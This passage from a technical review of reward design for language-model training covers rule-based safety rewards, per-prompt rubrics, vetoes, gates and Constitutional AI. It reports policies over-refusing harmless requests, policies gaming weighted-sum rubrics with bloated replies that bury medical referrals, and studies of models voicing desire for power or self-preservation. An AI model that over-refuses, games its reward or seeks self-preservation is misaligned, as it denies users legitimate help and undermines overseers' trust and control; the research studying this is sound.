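Suppose a user asks for malware and the policy could respond in three ways. The preference reward model does not account for safety, so it gives the highest score to the response that contains the malware. A developer sets the class weights by hand at 1, 1/3 and −1, and the grader gives every class a probability of 0 or 1. The weights come from one of the paper's experiments, and the other numbers in this example are invented.

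| Response | $R_{\text{rm}}$ | Hand-set weight | Total | Refitted weight | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.93 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Forbidden answer | 2.0 | −1 | 1.00 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

With the hand-set weights, the good refusal scores highest, but the forbidden answer still scores higher than the judgmental refusal. This matters if the policy rarely produces a good refusal early in training, because when it samples only the other two responses, the malware gets the higher reward. The example follows the paper's simplified rules, which put judgmental refusals in the middle class. The full rules class them as "unacceptable", with a hand-set weight of −1/3, which would lower the judgmental refusal's total to 0.27 and widen the gap.

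A loss above 1 means that a pair is in the wrong order. For the judgmental refusal against the forbidden answer, the loss is 1 + 1.00 − 0.93 = 1.07. The loss is 0.43 for the good refusal against the judgmental one and 0.50 for the good refusal against the forbidden answer, so both of these pairs are in the right order but less than one point apart.

Each pair with a positive loss raises the weight of the better response's class and lowers the weight of the worse one's. The judgmental refusal is better in one pair and worse in another, so the changes to its weight cancel out at first. Fitting therefore starts by raising the weight for good refusals and lowering the weight for forbidden answers. With weights of 1.5 for good refusals, 0.4 for judgmental refusals and −2.0 for forbidden answers, the two scores in every pair differ by at least one point, so all three losses are zero.

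Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. The fit includes a penalty on large weights. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the rules should be just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences, so that the preference reward model can still influence writing style, for example.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers measure how often a flawed response outscores the ideal one on prompts not used for fitting. This error rate does not depend on how flawed responses rank against each other. In the example, it would be zero even with the hand-set weights, because the good refusal already ranks first. A developer who looked only at the error rate would not notice that the malware outranks the judgmental refusal.

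### What the weights and other components contribute

Mu and colleagues compared fitted and hand-set weights in full training runs, and removed other parts of the method one at a time. The percentages below are for their medium-sized policy.

| Training set-up | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
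| Hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Fitted, without $R_{\text{rm}}$ on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| Fitted, without imitating ideal responses first | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| Imitating ideal responses, then helpfulness reward only | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |

The hand-set weights made the policy somewhat safer than the fitted ones did, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Multiplying them by ten increased both effects. In the malware example, the larger weights would give totals of 10.5, 3.9 and −8.0, which puts the responses in the right order but leaves the preference reward model with almost no influence. Without the multiplication, the policy learned to refuse but hardly ever in the right style, probably because the differences between kinds of refusal were too small to matter beside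 $R_{\text{rm}}$. The hand-set versions applied weights only to the five classes, while the fitted version could weight individual propositions, so part of the fitted version's advantage may come from the extra features.

The last row shows that reinforcement learning can undo earlier training. After being trained to imitate the ideal responses, the policy wrote 56.2% of its hard refusals in the ideal style. Further training on the helpfulness reward alone reduced this to zero, and the policy kept the style only when the style was also rewarded.

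The mix of training prompts also affects behaviour, separately from the reward formula. Raising the proportion of requests that call for a hard refusal made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Using more safety prompts overall mainly improved refusal style. Soft refusals were poor at first, when training included about a quarter as many prompts for them as for compliance. Making the numbers roughly equal improved the style of soft refusals without worsening the other safety measures.

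### How good the grader has to be

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 labelled responses. Average accuracy rose with size, from 43.8% for the smallest to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. Because they also used these responses to tune the questions, accuracy on new responses could be lower.

The graders' accuracy varied widely between propositions. The largest grader was right 99.2% of the time about insulting language, but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response answered the request completely and accurately. Larger graders weren't always more accurate. Accuracy on whether the response stated an inability to comply fell from 94.4% for the second-smallest grader to 29.1% for the next size up, then rose to 98.3% for the largest.

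Even the smallest grader, worse on average than a coin toss, produced a usable ranking in some cases. After fitting, a flawed response outscored the ideal hard refusal in only 5.2% of comparisons. For requests the model should comply with, however, the error rate was 32.7%, compared with 1.5% for the largest grader. The good result on hard refusals may be due to consistently wrong answers still being informative. If a grader gives a low probability whenever a statement is true, the fitting procedure can recover the right order by assigning a negative weight, an adaptation that hand-set weights can't make.

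In training, grader size made little difference to safety, but larger graders led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Refusal style was worse with mid-sized graders than with small or large ones. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mostly rewarded refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well. Mid-sized graders could teach it to refuse less often but not to use the right style when it did refuse, and only the largest could teach both. A developer who tested only for disallowed content would therefore have seen little reason to use a larger grader.

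### What remains unwritten

Each proposition is a short sentence whose meaning depends heavily on the examples in the grader's prompt. The paper illustrates "judgmental" with "That request is reprehensible," but "Please remember to respect other people's privacy" is harder to classify. To settle such cases, the researchers compared the grader's answers with their own labels and revised the prompt until most of the mistakes disappeared. For the grader, they used a model trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

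The cut-offs used in evaluation are another unwritten rule. The reward uses probabilities, but to measure the trained model's behaviour, the researchers turned them into yes-or-no labels, using cut-offs chosen to fit the 518 labelled responses. The percentages in the table of training set-ups depend on these cut-offs and come from the same kind of grader as the reward, so an error in the grader could improve both the reward and the test result. Mu and colleagues acknowledged this risk and also had researchers who knew the policies evaluate responses by hand.

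The rules also don't determine which response type applies to a given prompt. Training used automatic labels for this, and about 10% of the "hard refusal" labels and 15% of the "compliance" labels differed from human labels. If a harmless request is labeled "hard refusal", the reward will teach the policy to refuse it even if the grader answers every question correctly.

Some propositions get a fitted weight even though no written preference covers them. When the model should comply, for example, judgmental language doesn't affect a response's class, so a complete answer that scolds the user can still count as ideal. Because the ranking ignores judgmental language, its weight can reflect whatever else the judgmental responses in the synthetic data had in common.

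Finally, the weights depend on one particular preference reward model. If a developer replaces $R_{\text{rm}}$ in the malware example with a version that gives the forbidden answer 4.0 instead of 2.0, but keeps that example's refitted weights, the answer totals 2.0, the same as the good refusal, although no rule has changed. The method can work with different reward models, but the weights need refitting for each one. When Mu and colleagues added rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the policy became safer and refused about 10% fewer harmless requests. The same problem can arise during a training run, because the fit covers only the synthetic responses and the policy may learn to write forbidden answers that $R_{\text{rm}}$ scores higher than the synthetic ones.

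The training algorithm can also change the balance between reward components. Mu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Unlike PPO, GRPO standardises rewards within a group of responses to one prompt, so under GRPO, fitted weights are no more reliable than a rubric's stated weights as a guide to each component's influence. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a safety classifier with several rewards, addresses this by normalising each component separately before combining them.

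### Choosing the rules for each pair of responses

A developer can apply 21 propositions to every response, but larger collections of rules are expensive to grade and most of the rules are irrelevant to any one prompt. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, select five rules for each pair of responses. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A language model then scored responses from 0 to 1 on every rule. If $\psi_i(A)$ and $\psi_i(B)$ are the scores of two responses on rule $u_i$, the method picks the five rules with the highest values of

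$$\left|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)\right| + \gamma \, \mathrm{sim}(x, u_i)$$

The first term measures how strongly the rule separates the two responses. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how similar the rule's text is to the prompt $x$. Suppose a user asks how to put out a fire at work. If both responses score 0.9 on a privacy rule, that rule doesn't help decide which is better. If they score 0.9 and 0.3 on a rule about physical danger, the method will probably select that rule. But a large gap can also come from a mistake in one of the scores, so the method tends to select rules with grading errors along with rules that reflect real differences.

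To avoid scoring all 100 rules for every new pair, Li and colleagues trained a small model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five rules to use. A larger model scores both responses on those five, and the response with the higher average is labelled as preferred. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs this way and used them to further train an existing preference reward model. The policy then trains against this reward model, rather than being scored on the rules directly as in OpenAI's method.

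The score on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the right response in a pair, rose from 92.7 to 95.1. The published version, *RuleAdapter* (2025), reports that the model still led the benchmark's safety ranking in May 2025. Choosing five rules at random for each pair gave 93.3, and using all 100 gave 93.9, so careful selection added between one and two points.

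That gain came with a shift towards refusal. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2% on questions that a model should not answer, but fell from 96.4% to 93.2% on harmless questions with alarming words, where the reward model should prefer an answer. The other ways of choosing rules kept accuracy on these harmless questions above 95%. The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs of human preference data. The overall safety score was 93.7, compared with 91.2 for the human labels, but accuracy on harmless questions was 89.6% instead of 94.0%. A likely reason is that the collection contains only safety rules, which a refusal rarely breaks, so the selection can favour refusals even if no rule tells the model to refuse more often.

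### Multiplying safety and helpfulness

OpenAI changed the form of the reward for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced the sum with a product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on the written policy for the type of request. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two, so a severe violation, which has a safety score of 0, earns 0 however helpful it is. In a sum, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any fixed penalty, as in the malware example. The product still allows some trades of safety for helpfulness. A fully helpful answer with a borderline safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than a perfectly safe alternative with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

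The GPT-5 reward also changed what counts as a good refusal. Under the 2024 rules, an ideal hard refusal contained only an apology and a statement of inability. The new reward gives credit for explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives. This suits requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as questions about fireworks, where the model can give general information without operational details. It also requires the reward models to assess how much detail is dangerous and how useful an alternative is.

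Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, the new version was safer than the one trained to refuse. On other requests, the two were about equally safe. The new version's safe responses to malicious requests scored over a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, though a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, which favours the new style. Human reviewers also found the new version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other's. Since the new training also used different example responses, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the product.

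Fixed weights and proposition prompts must also be revised whenever the policy changes. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model that takes the safety policy as part of its input, so a developer can change the rules by editing the text. Its training data included stricter and looser versions of the same guideline, which taught it to give graded scores instead of near-certain verdicts. They multiplied its score by a helpfulness score and used the product to train a 7-billion-parameter model to follow policies that were not in the reward model's training data. The resulting models had the best combined scores for safety and helpfulness, often because they were more helpful and no safer. Under one publisher's policy, for example, the model scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, while the model trained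 with the most cautious alternative scored 0.92 and 3.80.

Editing a rule's text gives a developer only partial control over how the reward model applies it. Jiang and colleagues took responses that violated a single category of the policy, and their reward model marked 84.3% of them as unsafe. When they deleted that category from the policy, the model still marked 71.8% as unsafe. The figure fell to 13.5% only when they replaced the category with explicit permission. They attribute the remaining unsafe labels to a bias towards common safety norms that the model acquired in training.

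## A separate rubric for each prompt

OpenAI's safety propositions can cover thousands of prompts because the same questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, apply to all of them. Outside safety, a good answer about chest pain has little in common with a good answer about solubility or a good short story. Many researchers therefore use a separate rubric for each prompt in medicine, science and writing, listing the facts, steps and mistakes that matter for that prompt.

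### Who writes the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two collections of about 20,000 prompts each, one for medicine and one for science. Expert-written rubrics would have been expensive at that scale, so GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the scientific ones. The models worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert judgement, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The medical rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

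One medical question gives a patient's weight and blood values and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric for this question has seven criteria:

| What the response should do | Label | Weight in training |
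|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommend about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explain why a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 |
| Show the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Use the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interpret the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoid omitting the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

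The researchers chose the four weights by hand and used them for every prompt. The weights here add up to 5.3, so the recommended dose determines only 19% of the reward, even though it could decide whether the patient comes to harm. Showing the steps, using the patient's data and interpreting the base deficit together determine 32%. Any mistake in the reference answer also ends up in the rubric. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose, training would teach the policy to recommend it.

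### Adding up the verdicts

For each criterion, a grader reads the prompt and the response and decides whether the response meets it. Mahmoud and colleagues combine these verdicts with a formula that also covers criteria for undesired features, which have negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k \, g_k \; + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| \, (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ describes the response and 0 if it doesn't. The response earns the absolute weight of each desired criterion it meets and each undesired criterion it avoids. Dividing by the sum of all the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

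Suppose a rubric has desired criteria worth 5, 2 and 1, and a serious error worth −3. A response that meets only the first criterion and avoids the error scores (5 + 3)/11, or 8/11. A response that meets all three and makes the error scores (5 + 2 + 1)/11, which is also 8/11. The policy therefore learns nothing about the error from a group containing only these two kinds of response.

The two minor criteria together are worth as much as the penalty for the error. If another minor criterion worth 1 were added and only the response with the error met it, that response would score higher, 9/12 to 8/12. A longer rubric can therefore weaken a penalty even if the penalty's weight stays the same.

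*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, normalises differently. It subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the positive weights alone, and raises any negative result to 0. Both responses in the example then score 5/8. For responses to the same prompt, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO's normalisation removes both differences, so the formulas usually produce the same advantages.

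The exception is a very poor response. Under the first formula, an empty response scores 3/11 because it avoids the error, while a response that makes the error and meets no criteria scores 0. Under the second formula, both score 0, so the policy gets no credit for failing in the safer way.

### One score for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees all the criteria with their labels and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically", so the rubric no longer determines their relative weights. For the two responses that tied at 8/11, the grader might give 7 to the one that avoids the error and 4 to the other, or the reverse, and a developer could not work out either rating from the rubric.

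The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and grading them with GPT-4o-mini. They compared the two rubric rewards with three simpler ones: a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a similar rating for which the grader also saw the reference answer, and a fixed list of generic criteria used for every prompt.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative improvement over the rating without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It did only slightly better than ratings with a reference answer. Generic criteria did worse than rubrics for individual prompts.

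GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses, so the policy may have learned some of that grader's preferences. This is less of a concern for the GPQA-Diamond result because the questions have fixed answers. Formatting is also unlikely to explain that result, since GPT-4o looked for the chosen option whenever a program couldn't extract it.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a language model. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

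| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the grader either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. The expert information in the reference answer seems to matter more than which model writes the rubric. Policies trained with rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, while the policy trained with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%.

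The labels made little difference. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write may be too vague to help.

Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criterion changed a score. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge this but call fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports that concern with a test that changed the aggregation but kept the criteria word for word. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and used a language model to grade its responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each prompt. Appropriateness was the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the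 response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, the policy covered more of each rubric, but its appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text. Using the single overall score instead recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness.

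The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A version of the policy with half the length limit wrote 42% less, but its appropriateness was still only 27.1.

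### Vetoes and gates

A developer can write the most important trade-offs into the reward instead of leaving them to the grader. The simplest way is a veto. *CARE* (2026) marks some criteria as hard constraints and multiplies the ordinary reward by their verdicts:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{k \in \text{hard}} s_k$$

Each $s_k$ is 1 if the response respects the constraint and 0 otherwise. If avoiding the serious error in the 8/11 example were a hard constraint, the response that makes the error would score 0 and the other would keep its 8/11. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar veto for questions about images, where a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the other criteria and for the final answer.

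A gate instead withholds credit until a response meets certain requirements. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria for image questions into essential and additional ones, and scores each from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, the additional criteria refine the score. With three training sets, the full method beat training on checkable final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The method also changes how graders check each criterion, so the gate accounts for only part of that gain.

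*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the same idea to groups of criteria, which follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its combined weight only if the response meets everything in it. This makes easy criteria less valuable on their own. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of meeting all three is

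$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 = 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$$

Raising $p_3$ by one percentage point adds 0.0081 to this probability, while raising $p_1$ by the same amount adds 0.0009. Improving the hard criterion is therefore nine times as valuable as improving the first, whereas in a weighted sum improving any of the three would be equally valuable.

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In a check before training, adding a needless high-risk test to a response raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. Training without the failure clauses reduced average appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small drop given the variation between runs.

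When every response in a sampled group fails a strict gate, all of them score 0 and give GRPO no training signal. When the whole rubric was a single all-or-nothing group of criteria, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses had identical rewards within the group. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups of criteria, but coverage was lower. A gate also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader judges each criterion separately and wrongly rejects 5% of those that are met, a response that meets all four criteria in a group loses credit for the group about 19% of the time.

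In medicine, giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as giving all or nothing, so the evidence doesn't show that a gate has to be strict. None of the alternatives brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, and the researchers point out that groups can still compensate for one another. The benefit also depends on the subject. In science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while regrouping the original criteria or using one overall score recovered at most 3.2. In writing, the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not explain why.

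Another remedy is to record which criteria depend on others. Otherwise, a response might name the wrong illness and still earn points for explaining its treatment. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt and adjusts each criterion's score before adding up the scores. This is more precise than a veto on the whole response, but a person or a model has to identify the dependencies correctly.

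### Verdicts as evidence of quality

With vetoes and gates, developers must still decide how much each criterion counts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., September 2026) proposes treating the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, is borrowed from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

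Each response has an unknown quality $z$. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_k$ and a discrimination $a_k$, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that a response meets the criterion is

$$P(g_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\left(a_k (z - b_k)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the system updates it with new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, after allowing for a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

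This can separate responses that a weighted sum would treat alike. In an example with three equally weighted criteria, the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, each discrimination is 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. A response that meets the two easier criteria gets an estimated quality of 0.34. One that meets the two harder criteria but fails the easiest gets 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence against high quality. A weighted sum would give both responses 2/3.

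Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four collections of prompts. On average, the policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. Gains were larger, at 2.8 to 5.6 points, on medical and scientific criteria that the untrained model often missed. With two other policies, the average differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the overall advantage is uncertain.

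The method assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each criterion, and that once a response's quality is known, the verdict on one criterion gives no further information about the verdict on another. A rubric that rewards both completeness and brevity can violate the first assumption, because adding detail helps with one and hurts the other. Two criteria that require nearly the same fact violate the second. The researchers found that estimated quality explained 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, and that most of the remaining dependence was between similarly worded criteria.

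The method also ignores the assigned weights when it estimates quality, so it doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. If all four criteria in the 8/11 example had the same difficulty and discrimination, the response with the serious error would get the higher reward, because it has three favourable verdicts and the other response has only two. The pattern of verdicts shows what good responses usually have in common, but a rare and dangerous error may need its own veto.

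### Small graders and the cost of grading

Separate verdicts take a lot of computation. With 16 responses and 7.5 criteria, explicit aggregation needs about 120 verdicts for each prompt, while implicit aggregation needs only 16 ratings. Still, when Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, the run took roughly 95,000 verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash and cost only about $12. The average rubric score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers also used those prompts to choose the best checkpoint. When a different grader scored newly generated responses, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance.

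Rubric Response Theory can reduce the number of verdicts needed, since its estimates also indicate which criteria would be most informative about the responses being graded. Grading only half the criteria kept the average score within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full grading. On medical and scientific prompts, it cut calls to the grader by 49% and the time per training step by 24–29%.

Developers can also use a cheaper grader, but these vary widely in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several with the majority verdict of their panel of stronger models. The columns headed "wrongly met" show the percentage of all verdicts in which the grader judged a criterion met but the majority judged it unmet.

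| Grader | Agreement, medicine (%) | Wrongly met, medicine (%) | Agreement, science (%) | Wrongly met, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

A model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy as a grader here, since the 20-billion-parameter model was far more accurate than the 30-billion-parameter one. The weaker graders mostly erred by giving too much credit, which is worrying in a reward because the policy can earn points for things it hasn't done. Some small models are barely usable as graders. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on chatbot conversations, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference labels no more often than chance.

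A rubric can make a small grader more useful. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader, the trained policy scored 0.267 with rubrics and 0.220 with plain ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the two scores were almost equal.

A small model's internal activations may also encode better judgements than the verdicts it writes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded a Qwen3 model's activations after it had read a response and a criterion. Without changing the model, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from these activations. On science rubrics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a macro-F1 of 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts and 0.835 with the probe. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and has a maximum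 of 1.

They then used the probe's probabilities as rewards for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when an 8-billion-parameter grader wrote out its verdicts. The larger grader took 10.7 times as long to grade, but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long, because grading ran in parallel and other parts of training took time too. Labelling the probe's training data cost about $2.43.

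GPT-4o supplied the probe's labels and graded the final policies, so its mistakes could have affected both. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's in 72 of 100 cases, which suggests that the improvement was real. A probe trained on science rubrics was less accurate on medical rubrics than a probe trained on medicine (0.718 versus 0.782).

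Accuracy on fixed responses did not predict which probe would train the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter probe was the most accurate, at 0.864, but the policy it trained scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, leaving GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

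## Broad principles and rules inferred from preferences

A rubric written for one prompt spells out most of what a response has to do, but two other designs leave most of the rule unwritten. In one, a grading model interprets broad principles. In the other, a language model infers rules from past choices.

### From a principle to a reward

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) use a list of principles, which they call a constitution, in two stages. In the first, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, the researchers train a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

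The second stage produces the reward. The new model writes two responses to a harmful prompt, and the system draws one of 16 principles at random. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". A grader receives the conversation, the principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B). The system rescales the grader's probabilities for the two options to sum to 1. A preference reward model then learns from 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the policy trains against it as in RLHF.

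Suppose the grader gives option (A) a probability of 0.45 and option (B) 0.15. Rescaled, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model fits this pair best when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.75$, which means

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10$$

If the system recorded only the winner, the target would be 1, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that graded targets worked much better. When they had the grader reason step by step before answering, it usually gave one option a probability close to 1. They then limited the targets to between 40% and 60%, which makes the best-fitting gap between the scores at most $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The limit also restricts how strongly any one harm can count, although no principle mentions it.

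The random draw also settles conflicts between principles. Suppose that, for one kind of pair, 12 of the 16 principles lead the grader to give one response a probability of 0.9, and the other four lead it to give 0.3. Each pair is graded on only one principle, but over many similar pairs the reward model learns the average of 0.75. Each side is therefore weighted by its number of principles, even if the developer cares more about the four in the minority.

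The system doesn't use the text of the principles once the reward model is trained, so a developer who changes a sentence has to relabel the comparisons and retrain the reward model. Even so, 16 principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can read through and summarise. Bai and colleagues also argue that a developer can't avoid choosing some set of principles, even if they stay "hidden or implicit".

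Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new policies almost never gave evasive answers. The instructions somewhat favoured the new method, because they told workers to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply when both were harmless, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. Overtrained policies became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, which seemed to help.

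### Specific and general principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much detail a constitution needs. They wrote a targeted set of principles, with four for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. They also wrote a general set of nine differently worded principles for choosing the response that was better for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, they labelled the same pairs of responses under each set and trained a separate preference reward model on the resulting labels, so only the principles differed.

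Kundu and colleagues then checked whether the reward models scored harmless answers above risky ones in tests of nine related traits. The targeted principles did slightly better on average than the general ones. The general principles led to the harmless choice only about 60% of the time on statements in which a model insists on its own identity. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

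The general principles did better on ordinary harms, such as toxic or unethical advice, which the targeted principles did not mention. The test used 500 comparisons for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful response. A reward model trained with the general principles on a wider range of questions beat one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports the main argument for broad principles, that they can cover cases their authors did not list.

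On the trait tests, the general principles worked well only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. The next size down, 52 billion, did much worse. All the reward models were trained on labels from the same grader, so the smaller ones must have failed to learn the pattern in those labels. Parameter counts from 2023 are a poor guide to newer models, but labels based on a broad principle may still be harder to learn from than labels based on a narrow one.

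A policy trained with the general principles and human helpfulness comparisons was about as helpful as one trained with the original constitution and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. A policy trained without those comparisons became evasive after about 250 training steps.

Both policies trained on general principles also largely stopped expressing opinions. When asked whether their country should welcome immigrants, they declined to take a side. None of the nine principles requires neutrality, so it must have come from how the grader applied them or from the responses it chose between. Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that their approach leaves AI systems to interpret "good for humanity". They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and presumably on the text the grader was trained on. They also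 warn that a policy trained this way can appear robustly harmless and still fail unpredictably.

### How graders interpret vague principles

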